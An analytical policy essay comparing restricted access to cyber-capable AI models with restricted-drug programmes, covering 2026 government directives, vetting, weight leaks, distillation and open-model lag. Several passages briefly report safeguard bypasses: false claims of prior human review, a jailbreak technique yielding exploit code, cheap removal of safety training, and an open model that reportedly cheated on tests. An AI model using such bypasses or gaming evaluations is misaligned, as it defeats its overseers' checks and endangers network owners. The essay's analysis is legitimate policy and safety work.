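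Security testing comes closest to having a suitable profession. American penetration testers need no general state licence, but in Singapore it has been an offence since 2022 for firms or freelancers to sell this service without one. A developer could recognise that licence and let its holders approve access for their clients' work. A tester who approved his own jobs would still be like a doctor prescribing for himself, so the most dangerous work should need a second licensed tester's signature.

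Classifiers, the automated filters that screen requests and replies, can check every request immediately and at any hour, which no human gatekeeper could manage. But they can't telephone a network's owner to check a claim. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests* that government testers got past some of Anthropic's safeguards with tricks that included falsely claiming a human had already reviewed the request. A pharmacist who heard the same claim could ask for the reviewer's name. Anthropic said it had fixed the weakness in its safeguards.

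A government can call on its own scientists, demand evidence and punish people who lie to it. The US government took on part of the gatekeeper's job in 2026.

### Two American interventions in June 2026

Federal scientists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) were already testing unreleased models with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May the center extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. The testing did not determine which customers could use a model.

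President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, brought officials closer to that decision. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for designating "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber skills. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and to work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. As Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out, the 30 days run before release to those partners, so officials see the model earlier than they would if the period ended at public release.

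The order ruled out mandatory licensing. It also created no right that anyone could enforce against the government, so a firm that officials leave off the partner list can't rely on the order to challenge its exclusion.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known American use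 of export controls of this kind.

A gatekeeper who checks only nationality learns much less about a user than a doctor learns about a patient. The directive treated a foreign nurse who used Fable to draft a rota the same as a foreign intelligence officer, while an American criminal remained eligible.

The trigger was the Amazon report, in which researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reviewed the report over the next two weeks with the government, Amazon and other partners. It worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

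On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Four days later, it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

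OpenAI accepted a restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Also on 26 June, it announced that only a small group would get the model for the time being. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, put the group at roughly 20 customers, whom the administration had approved. Combs's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* reports that OpenAI used weaker wording, calling them partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The difference matters because officials have less power if they only receive a list of customers than if they can remove names from it. OpenAI had not named the customers, so outsiders could not judge the choices.

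OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It expected wider availability within weeks.

### An unpublished list of trusted partners

By mid-July the government's influence seemed to be growing. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, reproduced by ChinaTechNews, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approved releases, saying that testing was voluntary and that companies decided when and how widely to release their products (summarised in Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*).

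Both accounts could be true. A developer that had watched Anthropic lose two products in an afternoon might treat a request as an instruction. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already advised clients in June that the voluntary arrangements could become expectations that companies would have to meet in practice.

Officials finished the framework in early August but kept it private. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some details from people who had seen or heard about it. The framework exempted openly published models and applied only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it didn't clearly define either term. During the government's review, developers would have to store the model securely, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

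The June order established the partner programme to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but set no criteria for choosing partners. Axios found it unclear who would qualify, or whether foreign governments could. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. A water company that wanted to join had no published form to fill in and no standard to meet, whereas a dermatologist can look up exactly what iPLEDGE requires.

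Secrecy also made it harder to judge the government's independence from the sellers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although an official said the administration was also consulting many other companies. A regulator needs technical advice from the firms that know the product, but when only those firms can read the resulting rules, their smaller competitors can't tell whether the advice was self-interested. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

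Since then the administration has focused on how companies supervise themselves. In late September six companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee. It creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. On 3 December the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month and aim for a board-level review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

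None of those milestones concerns which customers get a model. Developers again run the ordinary vetting programmes. The government's clearest role in choosing customers is at Anthropic's highest cyber tier, where officials and the company review each applicant together.

The scientists who would supply the government's expertise are in a weak position. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report from November, says that CAISI, which had been renamed by then, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people quoted in the report hoped that closeness to the president would bring more money, while others feared that politics would shape its findings.

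### The security case and its critics

The government had good reason to worry about Fable 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same underlying model. A technique that completely removed Fable's safeguards would have given the general public those abilities. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Anthropic had alarmed everyone with its warnings about Mythos but conceded that "there was some truth to it". Giving selected defenders early access also makes sense, because they can fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model.

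The Amazon technique was much weaker evidence. Anthropic says several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that he saw no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose, and that almost nobody in his industry believed the government had a factual basis for acting. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with their concerns.

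Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only the reported technique. Sacks also accused the company of refusing to fix the bypass before the controls, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). But Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence by the day of the directive. If much weaker public models could produce the same output, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that output from attackers. Although the general fear was reasonable, this finding was a poor reason for a worldwide shutdown.

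The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a broader objection. It dislikes FDA-style approval, but considers the White House's approach worse in some ways because it has no public standard, published reasoning or proper appeal. FDA has to tie its decisions to specific risks under a statute. Cato argues that without such limits, officials can punish a company they dislike. Anthropic was an awkward test of official neutrality because it was already in a legal dispute with the government, which prescribers rarely are with a drug's maker. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and the company was suing over its treatment.

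Defenders of the government can argue that publishing a cyber test would help developers train models to pass it and might show attackers which skills matter most. That is a reason to classify the test, but not to keep a hospital from knowing what it must show to become a trusted partner. Urgency is a better defence, because a dangerous bypass could spread before a normal hearing. A statute could let officials act first, then require them to give written reasons within days and offer a quick appeal. The FDA has 30 days to explain a new safe-use element, and officials should probably have to explain a complete shutdown sooner.

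Anthropic accepts much of this. Even while protesting the directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. Cato also wants Congress to set the limits, though it prefers lighter regulation.

### Restrictions on access as restrictions on speech

Restricting a drug seldom raises questions of free expression. A language model produces text, so requiring official permission to release one resembles a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it takes place. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. Neil Chilson, a technology lawyer, raises this objection in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*.

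He was criticizing a proposal by Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, to release advanced models only after developers had proved them safe, as with drugs. He thought it reasonable to give defenders early access to powerful tools. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) objected to what the government actually did in June. He warned that a few people would control a powerful means of expression without democratic accountability.

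A model can do more than communicate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban addressed what the program did. A court could treat a working exploit the same way. The case for restricting an explanation of the exploit is weaker, and an essay about elections raises no comparable concern.

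That answer supports narrow filters better than it supports withholding a whole model. When only about 20 customers had GPT-5.6 Sol, novelists and campaigners who didn't need its cyber skills had to wait too. Their loss was modest, because they still had older models and the restriction was temporary. But if a developer can separate the dangerous function from the rest of the model, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable and Mythos, officials have less reason to delay the other functions.

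Calling the process voluntary doesn't answer the objection either. The First Amendment restrains the government and leaves a company free to choose its customers. But in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A court would have to decide whether the White House had coerced OpenAI or only asked, and whether it was targeting expression at all, since cyber risk is a plausible reason unrelated to anyone's opinions.

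The secret criteria are harder to defend on this ground. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down rules that gave a mayor nearly unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks. Such discretion lets an official favour friendly publishers without saying so. Making the criteria for trusted partners public would therefore help applicants and strengthen the government's legal position.

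### When the seller buys the gatekeeper

Licensed professionals score well on the four features, but a seller can compromise their independence by paying them. In 2012, FDA approved Subsys, a fentanyl spray from Insys Therapeutics, for adults with cancer whose pain broke through the opioids they already took. Insys then paid doctors and other prescribers through a speaker programme of supposedly educational talks, many of them shams, and expected prescriptions in return. Prosecutors said a physician assistant in New Hampshire wrote no Subsys prescriptions in the drug's first year on the market. After he joined the programme, he wrote more than 600, and Insys paid him about $44,000.

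In May 2019 a jury in Boston convicted the company's founder, John Kapoor, and four other executives of racketeering conspiracy. A judge later sentenced Kapoor to five and a half years in prison. Several prescribers also went to prison.

Individual enrolment records are not public, but the restricted programme's rules make it almost certain that these prescribers were enrolled. From 2012 all fast-acting fentanyl products of this type shared one REMS. To prescribe them for outpatients, a clinician had to study the training material, pass a knowledge test, enrol, and renew every two years. Pharmacies had to verify that enrolment before dispensing the drug. Hospitals could treat inpatients without an enrolled prescriber, but Insys was paying for outpatient prescriptions.

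Certification therefore worked as designed but did not stop the scheme. It confirmed that the prescribers were real, licensed and aware of the danger. They still knew their patients, owed them a duty of care and could lose their licences. They had lost only their independence, which the enrolment process did not test. They faced a real risk of losing their licences and going to prison only after investigators uncovered the payments.

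Insurers, who had their own money at stake, were a bigger obstacle for Insys. Many would pay for Subsys only if the patient had cancer. Insys set up a unit whose employees called insurers, let them think the call came from the doctor's office, and gave false diagnoses. The insurers often believed them, but because insurers asked for a diagnosis, Insys had to commit a further fraud, which prosecutors could then prove.

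An AI developer that appointed outside firms to vet customers would create a similar temptation, because it could reward a lenient firm with free use of its models, early access or referrals. Since 2013, drug companies have had to report most of their payments to doctors in a public federal database, and developers could likewise disclose what they give their vetters. Developers could also give someone else a financial reason to check customers. For example, a testing firm's liability insurer would have to pay if an unauthorised test damaged a stranger's network, so it would have good reason to ask for proof of the owner's permission before the test began.

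## What cheap copying does to a restricted supply

A factory makes each isotretinoin capsule, wholesalers and pharmacies count it, and the patient uses it up. A patient who gives half a month's supply to a friend has only half left. Neither can make more, so the patient has to go back to the pharmacy next month with a new test result. Restricted distribution depends on this scarcity. Anyone diverting a large amount has to do it one bottle at a time, which gives the pharmacy repeated chances to notice.

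Hosted access to a model restores some of this control. The provider's computers generate each answer on request, so customers can't stockpile queries the way patients can stockpile capsules, and they get no more answers once the provider closes their account.

Once a model's weights are public or stolen, the model is no longer scarce. A person who has a drug capsule can't use it to make more, but anyone who holds the weights can copy them, which takes little more than disk space. A single copy can also answer any number of requests.

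| | Capsule | Answer from a hosted model | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make another | The manufacturer | The provider | Anyone with the file |
| What the supplier can count | Capsules, as far as the pharmacy counter | Every request | Nothing that happens on other people's computers |
| What users keep after losing access | Their leftover capsules | Every answer they saved | The whole model |
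| When it stops being useful | When someone swallows it or it expires | For an exploit, when owners install the repair | When better models or stronger defences overtake it |

A tester who loses approval can still sell an exploit that the model has already written. But an exploit targets a particular flaw and usually stops working once that flaw is fixed, whereas someone with the weights can keep using the model to look for other flaws.

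A restricted capability can spread beyond its provider through open release, theft of the weights, distillation or independent development by a rival. Vetting customers does little to block some of these routes.

### Open release

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and at first restricted it much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic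 require for their most capable cyber models.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect only copies whose operators keep them switched on. The effects of the training are part of the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse them, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute.

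Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of a published model is poor evidence about the altered versions other people will make from it.

An attacker may not need to alter GLM-5.3 at all. The official version refused none of the 13 offensive scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. They published this for Anthropic, which sells a competing model, but Irregular's result is consistent with theirs.

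### Theft and leaks

Theft gives other people the weights against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers and judged their applications case by case. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and the files spread from one user's computer to another's. Meta asked websites to take down copies but could not remove those on private computers. Within days a programmer published software for running the smaller models on a laptop. That July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download under its licence.

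Meta had screened the researchers, but the restriction could last only if every recipient kept the file secure. A pharmacy programme can tolerate an occasional dishonest patient because that patient can divert only their own supply, whereas one careless or dishonest recipient of a model's weights can supply everyone. The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Mistral said an employee of an early customer had published a version of one of its older models.

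OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this risk by giving even their most trusted cyber testers access through an account, without the model's weights. A dishonest tester can copy only the model's outputs. To steal the weights, a thief would have to recruit an insider or break into the systems of the developer or a cloud company that serves the model. Customer vetting does almost nothing to prevent this, so a restricted model also needs strong physical and computer security.

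### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a rival's model by collecting its answers in bulk, without obtaining the weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

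These figures come from Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, and that industry partners had seen some of the same activity. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the campaigns to argue for export controls that would hold them back.

If the figures are right, limits on individual accounts don't work well here, because the average is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. The provider can see the pattern only by comparing accounts and finding variations of the same prompt sent tens of thousands of times. Anthropic says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed in ordinary customers' requests to hide its activity. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced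 it. The fraudsters most often got in through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, which are meant for honest users.

Distillation gives a competitor less than theft does, because the new model learns only from the answers its makers collect, and they still need chips to train it. Anthropic was selling Claude to the general public outside China at the time, so the campaigns got around a regional ban and ordinary account rules. A distiller would have far fewer accounts to hide among in a cyber tier with at most 75 users per organisation.

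A developer that sells a filtered version of a restricted model still exposes much of the model's general skill. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller could copy much of Fable's skill at coding and planning without asking for an exploit, and those skills probably help in building one.

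### Independent development by rivals

Even if a developer prevents theft and distillation, its rivals can build the same capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its API customers on 23 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI counted both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. OpenAI put safeguards on GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had no say in how widely OpenAI offered it.

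Drug law largely prevents this, since every manufacturer that sells isotretinoin in the United States needs FDA approval and has to take part in iPLEDGE. AI developers have no such shared programme, and an American one wouldn't bind a company in Beijing.

Z.ai seems to have developed at least some of GLM-5.3's skill itself. Axios reports that the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Such training requires suitable tasks and computing power, but not Claude's answers, and Z.ai was not among the companies Anthropic accused in February. Anthropic contends that the rapid progress of the labs it accused depends in significant part on capabilities they extracted from American models. If that is true of Chinese labs generally, better account checks would slow them down. But if most of their progress comes from their own training,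 only limits on chips or an agreement between governments would slow them much.

### Sodium oxybate and illicit GHB

The nearest drug parallel is sodium oxybate, a treatment for narcolepsy. It is the sodium salt of GHB, a sedative also used as a party drug and in sexual assaults. FDA approved the medicine in 2002 on the condition that the manufacturer distribute it through a single central pharmacy. Doctors and patients had to enrol, and the pharmacy kept central records and shipped the drug directly to patients.

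Wang, Swick and colleagues reviewed the programme in 2009 and found five reported diversions among about 600,000 bottles, or one in 120,000. Some diversions probably went unreported, but even a hundred times the reported number would be fewer than one bottle in a thousand.

People who wanted GHB had little reason to target the pharmacy, because illicit producers could easily make it from an industrial solvent. Estimated mentions of GHB in American emergency-department records rose from 56 in 1994 to nearly 5,000 in 2000. The medicine wasn't approved until 2002, so restricting it could not have prevented those cases. Congress put the solvent under federal control in 2000, but a complete ban wasn't practical because the solvent has many legitimate industrial uses.

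Attackers can use an open model instead of Mythos, much as people can obtain illicit GHB instead of the pharmacy product. Even perfect vetting by Anthropic would have no effect on an attacker who has downloaded GLM-5.3. Low diversion from the official programme is therefore weak evidence that attackers lack the capability. The programme may still be worthwhile because it avoids adding a second supply that is purer, in the case of the drug, or more capable, in the case of AI.

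AI is harder to restrict than GHB, partly because illicit GHB producers have to keep buying solvent as their customers use up each batch, while a published model can serve everyone indefinitely. Open models also keep improving, whereas illicit GHB is the same substance it was in 2000. Restricting a particular AI model is therefore useful mainly until an open model matches it.

### How far open models trail

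The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It then averaged the intervals. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to have a higher estimated score than the model it was catching up to.

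Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The index also leaves out some of the strongest closed models because their developers keep them to themselves.

For restricted cyber models, the lag on cyber tasks matters more than the overall lag. AISI tested two open models and found them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network comparison weaker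 evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks have no active defenders.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. About five months after the Mythos announcement, GLM-5.3 came close on one test. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

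Broader estimates still put GLM-5.3 behind the closed frontier. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October estimate from Epoch. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put it at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

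The lag also depends on which open model is tested. Kimi K3, from Moonshot, scored 32.2 percent overall in a joint British and American assessment in July, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a November test of a narrower task, finding planted flaws in web applications, the open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five commercial models (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*). The security vendor that ran the test used its own attack system and included no Anthropic model.

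Benchmarks built on familiar software can also mislead. In Irregular's tests with open-source code, remembered code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that reviewers examined. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so its effect on the measured gap is unclear. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for planning, but a cautious defender should assume four.

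### What a few months' delay is worth

Suppose a developer restricts a new model to defenders, open models catch up in four months, and defenders need six months to repair their systems. Attackers then have a comparable model for the last two months of repairs. The restriction still helps, because defenders have finished most of the repairs by the time attackers get that model.

In a hypothetical case, defenders repair 600 vulnerable systems at a steady 100 a month. If the developer released the model to everyone on the first day, an average of 300 systems would be exposed over six months, for a total of 1,800 system-months of exposure. If the developer restricted the model and an open model arrived four months later, only 200 systems would still need repair. An average of 100 would be exposed over the remaining two months, for a total of 200 system-months. The four-month delay would therefore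 remove eight-ninths of the exposure.

If L is the lag and R is the repair time, the remaining share of exposure is (1 − L/R)², or zero if L is greater than R. The first row below uses the two weeks that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3.

| Lag | Repair time | Gap left | Repairs finished before the open model arrives | Exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 6 months | 5.5 months | 8% | 16% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 67% | 89% |
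| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months | 33% | 56% |
| 7 months | 6 months | None | 100% | 100% |

These figures are illustrative, and the assumption of steady repairs is optimistic. If every system were fixed only at the end of the sixth month, the four-month delay would avoid two-thirds of the exposure. The calculation also assumes that no attacker has the capability earlier, which would be false if someone stole the weights or already had a comparable model.

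Who gets access during the delay matters even more. Suppose the owners of half the 600 systems can't use the restricted model and begin repairs only when the open one appears. Total exposure is then 1,000 system-months, only 44 percent less than with no delay. Restricting access to very few partners therefore loses much of the delay's benefit, unless those partners make widely used software. Anthropic's first partners included several such companies. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models reached malicious users. That is Anthropic's account of its own policy, and finding a vulnerability is only the first step in repairing it.

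A software fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, because some people are slow to update. AI makes that interval more dangerous, since an attacker can use it to study the fix and find the original flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them without human help.

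Attackers can now use an open model to turn published fixes into exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October report in which GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox fixes that were public but not yet in an update, producing working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes defenders write during the restricted period can therefore help attackers at the end of it. Software makers can reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which is useful however long the lag turns out to be.

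### The case for open models

Critics of restriction argue that it achieves little and does its own damage. Joshua Saxe makes the first point in his July essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that criminals could run an open model privately and use it to manage teams of hacking agents through the stages of an attack. On this view, developers and officials have focused on the model they can monitor, while a weaker, unmonitored one helps criminals more.

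Restriction can even drive honest users towards unmonitored models. Anthropic's worldwide suspension of Fable 5 in June raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and gave Chinese rivals an opportunity, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Once customers move to a privately run model, the provider can no longer log or filter their use.

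AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that if capable models stay behind paywalls, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies whose systems they can't properly inspect or adapt. With an open model, a hospital could test for hidden faults and keep patients' data on its own machines. The essay points out that others can also reduce harm, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. It recommends permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would deal with it.

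The essay concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, so its conclusion depends heavily on the claim that the best models at the time gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim was easier to defend in August 2025 than it is for cyberattacks now. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash chained two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model. The cyber tests don't show a similar change in other fields, such as persuasion or biology, so the essay's demand for specific evidence is still reasonable there.

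Open models help defenders as well. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers, whom a short partner list tends to leave out, should have advanced tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

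Delay has value even when open release is inevitable, as the reply to Delangue explains. If attackers adapt faster than defenders, giving both the same tool on the same day favours the attackers, and a head start for defenders helps correct that. But this argument supports a restriction only while the head start lasts. Once an open model matches a restricted one at some task, attackers can download the capability while honest users still have to fill in forms to get it. Developers should then relax the restriction on that task for verified defenders, and keep the strict tier for tasks that open models still can't do.

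Open developers could also create a longer head start themselves. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks, which in the six-month example avoids about 16 percent of the exposure. Two months would avoid 56 percent, and the public would still get the weights. But a rival may publish a similar model during those two months.

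## What restricted drugs suggest about the burden on legitimate users

Honest users bear most of the burden of a restriction, because an attacker with a capable open model doesn't have to apply for anything. The burden includes staff time, delay, and work they give up because the restricted product is too much trouble to get. Researchers have measured parts of this burden for restricted drugs. The United States has also recently ended two long-standing drug restrictions, which gives some idea of how much legitimate use they were preventing.

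### What prescribers report

*How Do Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Impact Clinical Practice?* (Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 5,331 doctors who prescribed any of eight restricted drugs, including isotretinoin, sodium oxybate, thalidomide and the antipsychotic clozapine. The researchers, some of whom worked at FDA, ran the survey between May 2022 and January 2023 and got 1,295 replies. Among those who answered each question, 68 percent thought certification gave them useful information about the drug, and 63 percent thought the safe-use requirements helped them talk to patients. But 57 percent said those requirements had delayed patients' access to the medicine.

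The survey is good evidence that delays are common, but its percentages could be some way off because only 24 percent of the doctors replied. About 1,120 doctors answered the question on delays, and 637 of them reported delays. If none of the other doctors had seen a delay, the true share would be 12 percent. If all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is likely, and the direction of the error is hard to guess, since doctors who resent paperwork might be more willing to reply so they can complain, or less willing to fill in a survey.

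*Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that about two-thirds of 196 clozapine prescribers thought the advantages of certification outweighed the disadvantages, although 60 percent said the blood-test requirement often caused delays. The researchers warn that they may have overestimated support, because some of the programme's strongest critics may avoid prescribing clozapine at all and so would have been missed by the survey. A survey of customers approved to use AI for cybersecurity would have the same weakness.

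Doctors' odds of reporting frequent delays were almost six times as high for isotretinoin as for sodium oxybate, even though sodium oxybate comes from a single central pharmacy. A likely reason is that isotretinoin must be authorized every month, and some patients have only a short time to collect it. If so, delays depend less on the number of suppliers than on how often a check recurs and how tight its deadline is.

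The burden also depends on staffing. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 31 doctors about four restricted drugs. Most said they would have taken the safety steps anyway. One spent about a minute on the forms, while another said the programme doubled the work for doctors and staff. A third was grateful that assistants handled the paperwork and thought it would be onerous without them. Since 28 of the 31 worked at academic medical centres, doctors in small practices may well have had a harder time.

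Some of the doctors were more willing to prescribe a dangerous drug because somebody else was also watching for problems. Vetted AI access could similarly reassure a security firm that worries about breaking the law. But the AI programmes' published admission steps include no training on the model, so customers take on the burden of certification without the benefit doctors reported most often, which was learning something useful about the product.

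### The buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine is an opioid medicine that treats addiction to stronger opioids and prevents fatal overdoses. Under a law passed in 2000, American doctors needed a federal waiver to prescribe it for addiction, on top of their medical licence and registration for controlled drugs. The waiver was separate from the REMS system but worked much like prescriber certification. Doctors had to take eight hours of training, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who became eligible in 2016, had to take 24. The government also capped the number of patients each prescriber could treat.

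Few clinicians obtained the waiver required to prescribe buprenorphine. *Changes in Buprenorphine Prescribing in Community Health Centers* reports that just before the requirement ended, 6 percent of physicians, 9 percent of nurse practitioners and 5 percent of physician assistants had one. In the communities studied in *Impact of the Communities That HEAL Intervention on Buprenorphine-Waivered Practitioners*, only about half of waiver holders were actively prescribing. Rural patients had the least access. More than half of small and remote rural counties still had nobody who could prescribe the drug by July 2020, according to *Implications of Increased Access to Buprenorphine for Medical Providers in Rural Areas*.

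Congress abolished the waiver through a budget bill, and from January 2023 anyone with a licence to prescribe controlled drugs could prescribe buprenorphine. The table uses figures from the University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians prescribing buprenorphine in December | About 42,100 | More than 53,600 |
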